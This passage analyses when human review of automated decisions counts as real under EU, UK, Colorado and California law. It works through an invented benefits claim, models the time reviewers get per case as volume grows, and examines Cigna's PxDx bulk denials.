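Much of the proportionality question can also be settled for all cases at once. The court held that fighting serious crime, but not ordinary crime, could justify collecting data on everyone who flies. Reviewers don't have to decide this again for each passenger. A benefits officer may also have little to weigh if the statute fixes the outcome, because the legislature has already done the weighing.

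The question arises again when the law allows a choice about how to treat a particular person. An authority that receives a match may be able to check the passenger's documents, search the luggage or hold the passenger for questioning. A search that delays one traveller by ten minutes may make another, who is travelling with a small child, miss the last connection of the day. Some of these facts are in the booking data, but there is no reason for the system to collect the others.

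The court required the passenger criteria to take account of "exonerating" circumstances as well as incriminating ones, partly to keep the criteria proportionate. That should reduce the number of people flagged for no good reason, but whoever writes the criteria has to think of the circumstances in advance. Koulu describes the decision-maker's discretion as the source of law's proportionality and common sense, so it would be odd to design a review that leaves it out.

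Proportionality also differs from accuracy in that two careful officers can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the harm is justified. More data would not settle the disagreement. An office can still reasonably expect each officer to know the relevant facts, consider at least one milder measure and give a reason for the choice.

Standard options make this faster. An agency that recovers overpaid benefits might offer instalments by default and require officers to ask one question about hardship. This is compatible with the rule against fettering, provided that officers can alter the instalments in response to the answer.

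### One claim through all three checks

The claimant with the late wages can serve as an example again, using invented figures and rules. She earns €900 a month and has received the benefit since January. Her employer paid her nothing in March or April, and then €2,700 in May. The income limit is €1,500 a month. For May, the software recommends "refuse: income above limit".

The officer starts with accuracy. The payroll record shows €2,700, but this confirms only that the software read the record correctly. The officer asks the claimant about it, and she sends three payslips. They confirm the total but show that €1,800 of it was for March and April, so the inference that she had earned €2,700 in May was wrong.

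Next, the officer looks up how the software counts income and finds that it counts wages in the month they are paid. The benefit rules count them in the month the claimant earned them, so her income for May was €900 and refusing the claim would be unlawful. The officer also confirms that the law lets the office use payroll data for this purpose.

The same rule also means that the office overpaid her for March and April. It paid her €600 for each month on the basis that she had no income, but someone who earns €900 should get only €400. The office therefore owes her €400 for May, but it overpaid her by €200 in each of the two earlier months, or €400 in total.

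The rules allow the office to recover an overpayment, so the officer now has a choice that was not in the recommendation. Taking back the full €400 at once would leave her with nothing for May, as the unlawful refusal would have done. To judge whether that is proportionate, the officer has to know more about her. She is two months behind on her rent because of the missing wages, and she reported the wages as soon as they arrived. The public has a legitimate interest in getting the money back, but nothing suggests it needs all of it this month. The officer decides to deduct €40 a month for ten months. A colleague might have chosen €20 a month or waived the debt, and it would be hard to prove either officer wrong.

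The next claim of this kind could take less time if the agency corrected how the software counts income and had it display the period each payment covers. Those changes would settle the legal question for everyone and much of the factual one, but an officer would still have to ask about the rent.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's 2024 AI Act makes some of these requirements law. It has special rules for high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Article 14 sets out how these systems must be designed for human oversight, and Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

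Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or override the output and to stop the system. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) notes that the article's main purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

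Nearly all of these abilities concern the machine. They would help the officer suspect that the software had misread the late wages, and override it. But an officer could have all of them and still know nothing about the claimant's rent. The duty to find out about the rent has to come from elsewhere, such as the benefit rules or the duty of reasonable inquiry.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions for use and make sure any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, which could help show later what the reviewer saw. It must also tell people when it uses one of the listed high-risk systems to make, or help make, decisions about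 them.

Authority is probably the hardest of these to verify. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites draft Commission guidelines under which adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn its output. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out that a regulator can see whether an organisation assigned and trained someone, but can't easily see whether that person can override the system. Formal power may not be enough either. The EDPS warns that operators may decide not to override a recommendation for fear of the consequences if it later proves correct.

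Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the Act only partly supports fair oversight, partly because it lacks provisions on organisational oversight and on the duration of oversight. Article 26 also sets no minimum time per case. One could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time to do the job, but an agency under pressure might prefer to read it as technical support only.

These duties do not yet apply to the listed high-risk uses. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed them to 2 December 2027 on the grounds that technical standards and national arrangements for enforcing the Act were late. The new date for these uses applies to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 14 and 26. The final text, dated 8 July 2026, has been published in the European Union's Official Journal. This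 amendment is already law, unlike the separate proposal to change Article 22 of the GDPR.

Many public bodies will have longer to comply. For a high-risk system already in use before the new date, the Act generally applies only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An agency that installed its benefits software in 2026 and has not significantly changed its design could therefore wait until then. The amendment also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, which could explain how much time "necessary support" involves.

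## When does the law treat a human review as real?

The AI Act's oversight duties will not apply to benefits software before December 2027, but data protection law already imposes duties on organisations when no person was really involved in a decision. The organisation may need a special legal ground for the decision, and it must give the person affected extra rights. Most of these duties do not apply if a person was really involved.

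The officer who confirmed "refuse: income above limit" is a hard case because he did more than click "approve" but looked only at data the software had already used. Whether the law treats his review as real depends on where he works.

### Europe's "token gesture"

Article 22 of the GDPR does not define human involvement. The usual starting point is the guidelines that the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection regulators, revised in February 2018. Under these guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The oversight has to be meaningful, not a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely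 automated.

The officer presumably had the authority to change the refusal. It is harder to tell whether the officer considered "all the relevant data", because the reason for one unusual month was as relevant as the payroll record but was not in the file. The guidelines don't settle whether a reviewer has to look for facts that the organisation does not hold. They are also only the regulators' interpretation, so a court could be stricter or more lenient.

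The CJEU took a fairly strict view in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), a credit-scoring case decided in December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. When the applicant asked how it had arrived at the score, SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it had decided nothing, because lenders make their own decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

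The court wanted to close a gap that would have left the applicant unable to get an explanation from either the bank or SCHUFA. The bank had made the decision but could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could explain it, claimed to have made no decision. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person never objects.

After *SCHUFA*, an organisation can't rely on a signature at the end of the process. If a separate state agency calculated a fraud score and benefits officers refused nearly everyone who scored badly, calculating the score could itself be the decision, and the agency would have to comply with Article 22. But the court set no threshold for what counts as drawing strongly on a score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. Such close agreement suggests strong reliance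 on the score, but careful reviewers would also agree with a good system most of the time. In the invented benefits office, where 5% of recommendations are wrong, officers who caught every error and made none of their own would still confirm 95%. To tell them apart from officers who simply follow the software, someone would have to find out what they did before they agreed.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined whether Uber's employees had really made the decisions to close several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. The drivers had sued, and Uber replied that its employees had investigated and decided themselves. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court ruled that Uber had not shown its employees' involvement to be much more than symbolic. In related rulings on the same day, it applied Article 22 to several of the systems that Uber and its competitor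 Ola used to allocate rides or calculate drivers' earnings.

The Uber ruling helps people who suspect that a human review was nominal, because Uber lost by failing to show what its employees had done. In an ordinary public law case, the claimant usually has to prove that the review was nominal.

The Dutch data protection authority published practical guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025. It covers the reviewers, the technology and its design, the working process and the organisation's governance. A competent reviewer with full formal powers may still have no real influence if the screen is confusing or there is too little time. The guidance treats time pressure as a warning sign but sets no minimum time per case.

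### Britain's test for every decision

Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health information. Article 22C requires organisations to tell people about solely automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows a minister to specify by regulation which cases do or don't count as having meaningful human involvement, so the government could change the test without a new Act.

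The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has drafted guidance on applying the test. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, updated on 31 March 2026 and still a draft in June, says a reviewer should assess the decision when the review can still affect the outcome, and should have the ability, discretion and authority to change the decision. The reviewer should also be trained in the system's logic, limitations and risks, and take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

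The ICO expects reviewers to apply these criteria to every decision they make about a person. It considers ad hoc spot checks insufficient, because decisions that nobody checks have no meaningful human involvement. If the invented office checked a random 1,200 of its 12,000 monthly recommendations, the other 10,800 decisions would be solely automated. The checks might still be a good way to measure the software's error rate.

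The review also has to come before the organisation applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as review. The organisation should record how the human was involved.

The draft seems to require the reviewer to find out less. In one of its examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a certain number of times. An HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning, and the ICO counts this as meaningful human involvement. Nothing in the example suggests that the manager asked the employee why they were late. The ICO's last criterion also covers only the data and factors "on which the decision was based", whereas the European guidelines refer to all the relevant data.

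On this approach, the benefits officer's review could well count as real if he had the right training and was willing to change the result, because he reviewed the data behind the recommendation before the refusal took effect. A review that avoids the rules on automated decisions can still be unlawful. The claimant could argue that he should have asked about the wages, but she would have to rely on the older duty to make reasonable inquiries.

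The draft also leaves room to argue that the software made no decision. According to the ICO, a system that only applies a simple rule set by a human, such as which payment cards a business accepts, may not be making a decision of its own. An agency might say the same of an income limit. The argument would be weaker if the software had to work out which payments count as income. The ICO also treats a system that uses profiling to assess entitlement to a benefit as making a decision. But some consequential refusals could still fall outside the safeguards because the rule behind them was simple.

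### Colorado's presumption

Colorado has gone furthest in specifying how an organisation can prove that a review was real. Its legislators passed a law on automated decisions in 2026 to replace a 2024 AI law, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Colorado's law can apply even when a person makes the final decision. It covers a tool whose output "materially influences" an important decision about someone, in areas such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and public benefits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome.

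Outsiders can rarely tell whether a score affected an outcome, so the state's rules, which the attorney general adopted on 19 November 2026, include a presumption. It applies if the tool produces something like a score, ranking or recommendation about a person and the organisation reviews that output before or during the decision-making process. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article about recruitment, quotes the adopted text.

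The organisation can rebut the presumption with evidence such as the decision-maker's independent review or analysis of substantial information other than the tool's output. It can also show that the decision-maker had the authority and expertise for that review and "had the time reasonably necessary" to do it. A decision that was inconsistent with the output also counts as evidence.

In a hiring example from the rules, a manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's own review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager hires the top-ranked candidate without looking at anything else.

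The benefits officer would probably do worse in Colorado than in Britain. He consulted one payroll figure besides the output, but the software had already used that figure, so checking it is hardly an independent analysis of substantial information. The officer who asked for the payslips and looked up the rule on late wages would have much better evidence. Her file would also show what she did, which the organisation has to prove.

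Inconsistency with the tool's output is less helpful as evidence of a real review. If it refers to the particular decision, it can't help when a careful reviewer agreed with the tool. If it refers to the organisation's decisions generally, a manager could collect overrides as evidence, whether or not they were right.

#### The dispute over the presumption

Business groups objected before the attorney general adopted the rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) gave the US Chamber of Commerce's position on a draft from 6 October. Under that draft, the presumption applied when the decision-maker had reviewed the tool's output and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw argued that this confused correlation with causation, because the presumption would apply even when a trained reviewer had independently reached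 the same conclusion as the tool. A more accurate tool would therefore trigger it more often. He also thought the presumption would weaken the incentive to have any human review.

He is right that agreement proves little, for the same reason it proves little after *SCHUFA*. The presumption still seems reasonable, because the organisation, not the person affected, controls nearly all the evidence of how its staff decided. The argument about incentives depends on how readily the attorney general accepts rebuttals. If good evidence of review usually succeeds, companies have a reason to pay for real reviews and keep records of them. If such evidence usually fails, a company has the same duties whether or not anyone read the file.

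The adopted text, as Staney quotes it, no longer seems to require consistency for the presumption to apply. Seeing the output is enough, and inconsistency is now one way to rebut the presumption. This change addresses Crenshaw's objection to the wording, but it probably broadens the presumption.

The Chamber also wanted at least 12 months to comply, an estimate of the costs, and an exemption for tools that only apply fixed cut-offs. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that, at a public hearing, technology, banking and other business groups raised concerns about the short timetable and possible conflicts with existing laws. The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy organisations asked for stronger rules instead.

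#### Status and enforcement

According to Staney, the rules had been adopted but were not yet final on 3 December 2026. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, which gives individuals no new right to sue. Companies have 60 days to correct a violation.

A federal court order also restricts enforcement for now. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 law, and the US government joined on its side. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that xAI, the US Justice Department and the attorney general then jointly asked the court to suspend the deadlines in the case. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), dated 27 April, bars the attorney general from investigating or otherwise enforcing the law over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary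 injunction. The order also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session, which includes the present one.

The protection doesn't expire when the court rules, so if a company relies on a nominal review in January 2027 and the court rules in March, Colorado still can't pursue the January violation under this order. xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to file its request. If 19 November counts as final adoption, the deadline is 17 December 2026.

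#### Review after a refusal

Under Colorado's law, an organisation also has 30 days after an adverse decision to explain the tool's role, if the tool materially influenced the decision. The person can then ask for human review, to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. Staney reports that the organisation must confirm the request within 10 days and complete the review within 45, and that AI "may not assist". According to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the adopted rules specify when a company can decline.

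Under the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, an earlier version of the rules, the reviewer should, whenever feasible, be neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate. Senior managers must not steer the reviewer, and the organisation must protect the reviewer from retaliation. Its records must include timestamps, the evidence available to the reviewer and written reasons for the result.

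The August draft also allowed a real review to consist of either checking the system or considering the case. In one example, a shop's system refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer can stop after finding that the system worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold. In another, a property company decides not to renew a tenant's lease because of recorded rental violations, but the tenant has evidence that investigators cleared her of fault. The system never had this evidence, so checking that it worked would achieve nothing, and the reviewer has to consider the evidence.

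This is sensible, but it depends on someone noticing which kind of case it is. The tenant found the gap by asking for her data and reading it. The claimant with the late wages might ask for a review without knowing that the software counted wages in the wrong month. A reviewer who confirmed that the software worked as designed would then uphold an unlawful refusal. The Chamber objected that the October version of these provisions was still more prescriptive than the statute, which it said requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision.

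### California's two approaches

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, but they apply only when a business uses a tool to make a significant decision without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

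An employer whose hiring manager interviews every candidate and also looks at their scores would probably fall outside California's regulations, as long as the manager understands the scores and can depart from them. In Colorado, the same employer would start with the presumption against it. California's regulations are also narrower because they cover only businesses above certain thresholds and leave out insurance and public benefits, which Colorado includes.

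The requirement to consider "any other relevant information" could be demanding or easy to satisfy. A recruiter who reads a CV as well as the score has looked at other information, but might not have looked at the reference that explains a gap in employment. The test does not explicitly require reviewers to look for more information. There is much the same uncertainty in the European guidelines.

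A separate California law, Senate Bill 947, goes further. International Business Times' *California Adds New AI Protections For Workers* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, which bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that the bill's human review requirements apply when an employer "primarily" relies on such a system. The European Parliament had proposed similar wording for the GDPR, "solely or predominantly".

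According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill required a human reviewer to investigate independently and gather supporting information, such as managers' evaluations, personnel files, the worker's own output or interviews with witnesses. If the employer could not corroborate the system's output, it could not use that output against the worker. Of these tests, this one comes closest to requiring the reviewer to decide the case. An HR manager who only reread the clocking-in data would have trouble meeting it.

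### Time as a legal requirement

The tests agree more about authority than about the time a reviewer needs.

| Test | Who reviews | Authority needed | Must someone review every case? | Is time mentioned? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | A person competent to change the decision | To change the decision | Yes, to keep each decision from being solely automated | No |
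| Dutch guidance, 2025 | A person with the knowledge to assess the output | To depart from the output | As under Article 22 | Time pressure is a warning sign |
| UK Article 22A, with the draft guidance | A person trained to understand the system | To alter the decision | Yes, and spot checks are not enough | Only when the review happens, not how long it takes |
| Colorado, to rebut the presumption | The decision-maker, with subject expertise | To carry out an independent review | The organisation needs evidence for the decision in question | "The time reasonably necessary" |
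| Colorado, on request after a refusal | A trained reviewer | To approve, change or override the decision | No, only when the person asks and review is commercially reasonable | A 45-day deadline, but no minimum |
| California privacy regulations | A person who can interpret and use the output | To make or change the decision | Yes, to stay outside the regulations | Not in the three-part test |

Under Colorado's wording, an organisation can be expected to prove, among other things, that its reviewers have time to review cases. This matters because authority and training are easy to document even when reviewers have no time to use them. An agency can train an officer, give the officer full power to override recommendations, and then assign more cases than anyone could read. On paper, the officer would still meet most of the criteria used in Europe and Britain. A regulator there could argue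 that an officer with no time to consider the data had not considered it, but would have to derive this from a more general requirement.

How much time is "reasonably necessary" depends on the claim. A claim with one ordinary payslip may need two minutes, while the claim with late wages needs a call and perhaps several days for the documents to arrive. An average therefore proves little. The invented office's average of under four minutes after its expansion could come from review times that varied sensibly with the claim or from the same quick glance at every file. Individual timestamps are better evidence, although they record how long a file was open, not whether anyone read it.

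Comparing the recorded time for each case with the work it required would help show whether the officer reviewed it independently. If an officer approved a 40-page file in 50 seconds, the organisation would struggle to show that the officer had analysed it independently. A recorded time of ten minutes is harder to interpret. The organisation would also want a note of what the officer examined and why they agreed with the recommendation, which takes time to write.

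### Showing real review or automating openly

Under these tests, an organisation can pay for reviews good enough that its decisions don't count as solely automated or, in Colorado, as materially influenced by software, and so avoid some duties. Where the law permits, it can instead accept those duties and let the software decide openly.

In Britain, the organisation would mainly have to provide the safeguards in Article 22C. In California, a business covered by the regulations generally has to let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human with authority to overturn it, though there are exceptions, including one for some hiring and admissions tools. In Colorado, the organisation has to give notice, explain adverse outcomes and offer correction and human review.

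The invented office shows why open automation might be attractive. If the software decided all 48,000 claims a month and 5% of claimants asked for human intervention, the officers would have 75 minutes for each of the 2,400 cases. The claimant with the late wages would be much better off with that much time if she contested the refusal, but no officer would look at her case if she assumed the computer was right and didn't contest it.

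The 5% figure is only an assumption. The claimants who contest won't necessarily be the 2,400 whose recommendations were wrong, even though the two numbers are the same. A public agency would probably still need legislation to authorise the software to decide.

A third, cheaper course is to have officers approve everything quickly and call this human review. The organisation avoids the cost of real reviews and the duties that come with open automation. This is unlawful if the organisation has not met the conditions for automated decisions, but the people affected can seldom find out. Record-keeping requirements and rules that put the burden of proof on the organisation make this course riskier. Spot checks by a regulator could do the same, although the organisation's own spot checks don't count as review.

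Organisations are probably most tempted to present a token review as real where the law doesn't let them automate openly. Under Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, an organisation needs an exception based on a contract, explicit consent or legislation to make solely automated decisions with significant effects. Britain now allows such decisions more widely, but the ICO says that those based even partly on special category data need explicit consent, or else a contract or legal authority together with a substantial public interest condition. Disability benefit decisions depend on health data, which is in this category. An agency without the legal authority to automate these claims can't let the software decide, even with safeguards, so it has to show that officers really reviewed each claim.

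Where automation is lawful, a cautious organisation could review every case and also offer the safeguards. It would then have less to lose if a court found some of the reviews inadequate. Doing both costs more than doing either alone, but the claimant could ask someone to look at her wages again without first proving how an officer spent four minutes. On a related question, the ICO similarly advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone if they can't reliably tell which people a decision will affect significantly.

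## How much time does each case get when the volume grows?

Most of the legal tests for a real review set no minimum time, so the time per case usually depends on how many cases arrive and how many reviewers there are. In the invented benefits office, 3,000 hours of review a month allow an average of 15 minutes for each of the original 12,000 recommendations, but only 3.75 minutes for each of the 48,000 after the expansion.

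Officers can't spend all of that time considering the claim. If opening a file and writing a short note about the result takes two minutes, 13 minutes remain for the review before the expansion and 1.75 minutes after it. When the volume quadruples, the time for considering each claim therefore falls to less than a seventh of what it was.

### From minutes to missed errors

To estimate what the lost minutes cost, one has to assume something about how the detection rate depends on time. A simple curve for illustration is:

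detection rate = 0.9 × (1 − e^(−t/10))

Here t is the number of minutes spent on a case and e is about 2.718. The curve starts at zero, rises quickly and then levels off below 90%. A reviewer catches almost 9% of the errors in the first minute, but the fifteenth minute adds only about two percentage points.

Officers detect about 70% of wrong recommendations when they have 15 minutes per case, and about 28% when they have 3.75 minutes. With 5% of recommendations wrong, the office receives 600 wrong recommendations a month before the expansion and misses about 180. After the expansion, it receives 2,400 and misses about 1,725. Missed errors rise nearly tenfold because there are four times as many errors and the officers miss 72% of them instead of 30%.

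Officers now catch about 675 errors a month, up from about 420, so the agency's managers might think that the review has improved. If officers change only wrong recommendations, the override rate falls from 3.5% to 1.4%, which looks like a sign of better software.

Hiring more officers would reverse only part of the increase in missed errors. With 80 officers, each case would get 15 minutes and the detection rate would return to 70%, but officers would still miss about 720 errors a month. To miss only 180, they would have to catch 92.5% of the errors, and on this curve they never reach 90%, however long they take. If the office kept its 20 officers, the software's error rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.5% to keep missed errors at 180.

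All these results depend on the curve, which does not come from data. It treats every officer and every error as alike, gives each case exactly the average time, and leaves out training, tiredness and trust in the software. Other assumptions give different results:

| Assumption about detection | Missed errors at 12,000 cases | Missed errors at 48,000 cases | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The illustrative curve | 180 | 1,725 | 9.6 times |
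| Officers catch half the errors however long they take | 300 | 1,200 | 4 times |
| Most errors are obvious within a few minutes (t/2 instead of t/10) | 60 | 571 | 9.5 times |
| Detection is proportional to time, reaching 70% at 15 minutes | 180 | 1,980 | 11 times |
| The first five minutes find nothing, then the illustrative curve begins | 259 | 2,400 | 9.3 times |

The fourfold increase is the minimum unless shorter reviews somehow catch a larger share of errors. The number of missed errors varies much more than the rate of increase. If most errors are obvious, an office can review quickly and still catch three-quarters of them. If officers need five minutes just to understand a file, they will catch nothing by spending 3.75 minutes on every case, and the office would do better to examine some cases properly.

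A 2017 study of patent examiners by Frakes and Wasserman, cited in Naito's *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), provides some evidence that time matters in real offices. Promoted examiners get fewer hours for each application. After promotion they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid on average. This supports the assumption that less time means more missed errors, but a benefits office can't use it to choose a curve.

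### Why a busy office falls behind

If an office refused to shorten its reviews and its officers still spent 15 minutes on each case after the expansion, they would finish 12,000 cases a month and the backlog would grow by 36,000 a month. After six months, 216,000 claims would be waiting. By Little's law, a result about queues, the expected wait is the backlog divided by the number of cases finished per month, so a new claimant would wait about 18 months.

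Queues also build up before the work exceeds capacity, because claims arrive unevenly and some take much longer than others. An officer can catch up after a difficult morning only if they have free time afterwards, since unused time from a quiet hour last week can't be saved for this week.

In the simplest textbook model, one officer handles cases that arrive at random and vary in length. If the officer is busy for a share u of working time, the average wait before the officer starts a case is the average time per case multiplied by u/(1 − u). If cases average 15 minutes, the average wait is one hour when the officer is busy 80% of the time, two and a quarter hours at 90%, nearly five hours at 95% and about 25 working hours at 99%. Twenty officers who share a queue would start cases sooner, but their queue would also lengthen sharply as they came close to being busy all the time.

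Even before its expansion, the invented office needs all of its 3,000 hours to give 12,000 cases 15 minutes each. In this model, its backlog would never stabilize. To keep its officers busy only 90% of the time, it would have to shorten the average review to 13.5 minutes.

When a backlog appears, the quickest remedy is usually to spend less time on each case. Claimants and politicians notice a long wait, but they can hardly tell that each officer now spends four minutes on a file instead of ten. A production target, like the one the American disability judges fought, also reduces the time per case, even when there is no backlog.

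### When volume keeps outrunning capacity

Naito argues that review becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds capacity, an argument first made in a March 2026 preprint. Real review requires V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items in a period, L is the time needed to review one item to the required depth, and C is the available reviewing time. If a claim needs 15 minutes, the expanded office has 12,000 hours of work and 3,000 hours to do it in, so either three-quarters of the claims get no review or all of them get a less thorough one.

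According to Naito, such an overload persists under three conditions. First, people or organisations remain responsible for errors, so they can't leave the review to the machine. Second, review capacity grows slowly. Third, the items come from an open group of submitters who can use AI to produce more of them with little effort, as with patent applications. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

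Naito then compares a workload that grows by a percentage each year with hiring that adds roughly the same number of hours each year. The workload eventually exceeds capacity, however large the initial margin. If the workload grows by 30% a year and capacity doesn't otherwise grow, doubling the reviewing staff delays that moment by only 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the workload delays it by just 11.4 years. Slowing the growth helps more, because halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the remaining time. Naito therefore proposes limiting how much work enters the review.

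Naito argues that the number of harmful decisions can rise even if better software lowers the error rate. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. This is correct for those numbers, but harmful approvals would fall if the error rate dropped by more than two-thirds. The result depends on whether the number of applications grows faster than the error rate falls.

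The mathematics is sound, but Naito calls the capacity condition an uncalibrated hypothesis and limits the argument to open groups of submitters. A benefits office doesn't clearly qualify, because the number of possible claimants is limited and, in the invented example, the agency itself chose to extend the software. If the volume then stayed at 48,000, a single expansion to 80 officers would permanently restore the 15 minutes per case.

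"Nominal" also seems too strong a word for review under a moderate overload. On the illustrative curve, officers with 3.75 minutes per case still catch more than a quarter of the errors, which is poor but better than approval without real consideration. But the average can include both careful and nominal review if officers study a few files closely and click through the rest.

### Where the savings come from

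Software can give officers more time to think about each claim by collecting payslips or filling in forms for them. But agencies usually buy it to handle more cases with the same staff, or the same cases with fewer staff. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, says that organisations typically automate decisions because of pressure to be efficient.

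Suppose the invented office took 45 minutes per claim before it had software. Its 12,000 claims would have needed 9,000 hours, or 60 officers. The agency then buys software that is supposed to cut staff costs by two-thirds, and it keeps 20 officers, who have 15 minutes for each claim. If they went back to 45 minutes to consider each claim properly, the agency would have to rehire the other 40 and lose the whole saving.

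Some savings don't depend on shorter reviews. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions estimates, according to the ICO, that algorithms for detecting fraud in Universal Credit, a large welfare benefit, could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. The savings would come from stopping fraud, not from employing fewer officers. But officers still have to investigate the claims the algorithms flag, and if the department hires nobody for this, they will have less time for their other work.

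### Cigna's bulk denials

Former executives of the American health insurer Cigna told ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, that an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse screened the claim and a doctor employed as a "medical director" reviewed it. Paying the bill for a cheap treatment cost less than refusing it. To make refusals cheaper, Cigna drew up a list, known as PxDx (for "procedure to diagnosis"), of tests and procedures and the illnesses for which it would accept them. Software picked out claims that didn't match the list. According to former employees, the company's doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said that signing a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

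A 2014 company presentation shows how the savings depended on quick refusals. Cigna was considering adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and to save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Cigna added the test, but doing so would have lost money if each refusal had still cost a few hundred dollars to process.

In 2022 Cigna's doctors used the system to refuse more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described in March 2023. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with 75,000 hours if each refusal had taken 15 minutes. Medical directors also received a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases they had cleared.

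Cigna disputed this account in a public reply. It said that it used PxDx for only about 50 low-cost procedures and paid 94% of the claims automatically, and that the refusals made up less than 1% of all its claims. It also said that the software matched codes and used no AI, and that medical directors reviewed the claims whose codes didn't match. A physician could correct the code and resubmit the claim, or appeal. Cigna didn't say in the reply how long a review took.

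A patient's record may contain a reason that the code leaves out. This weakens Cigna's best argument, which is that if a refusal depends only on a code, looking at the code for longer achieves nothing. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 vitamin D test, which confirmed a deficiency. Cigna refused to pay. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read the record and found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal.

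Regulators and Congress began asking questions. According to a later ProPublica report, the chair of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce requested documents and noted that people in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans within the federal health programme for older people) appealed about one in five refusals to authorise a procedure in advance. About 80% of those appeals succeeded. These were not PxDx refusals, and people probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the figure doesn't show how often the bulk refusals were wrong.

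Six policyholders also sued in California. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Drozd assumed for the purposes of the motion that their allegations were true. They alleged that their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did decide, because they used the system. Judge Drozd rejected the reading that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", because it contradicted the plain language of the plans. He also wrote that doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm. He therefore held that the policyholders had adequately alleged a breach of a California law under which only a competent licensed health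 professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary.

Drozd did not find that Cigna had done any of it. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the policyholders hadn't identified the plan terms that covered their treatments, though he allowed them to try again. Three of the six also lost their claims about PxDx because Cigna presented evidence that it had never used the system on their insurance claims, and they had no evidence to rebut this. Like many claimants, they hadn't known whether a machine was involved.

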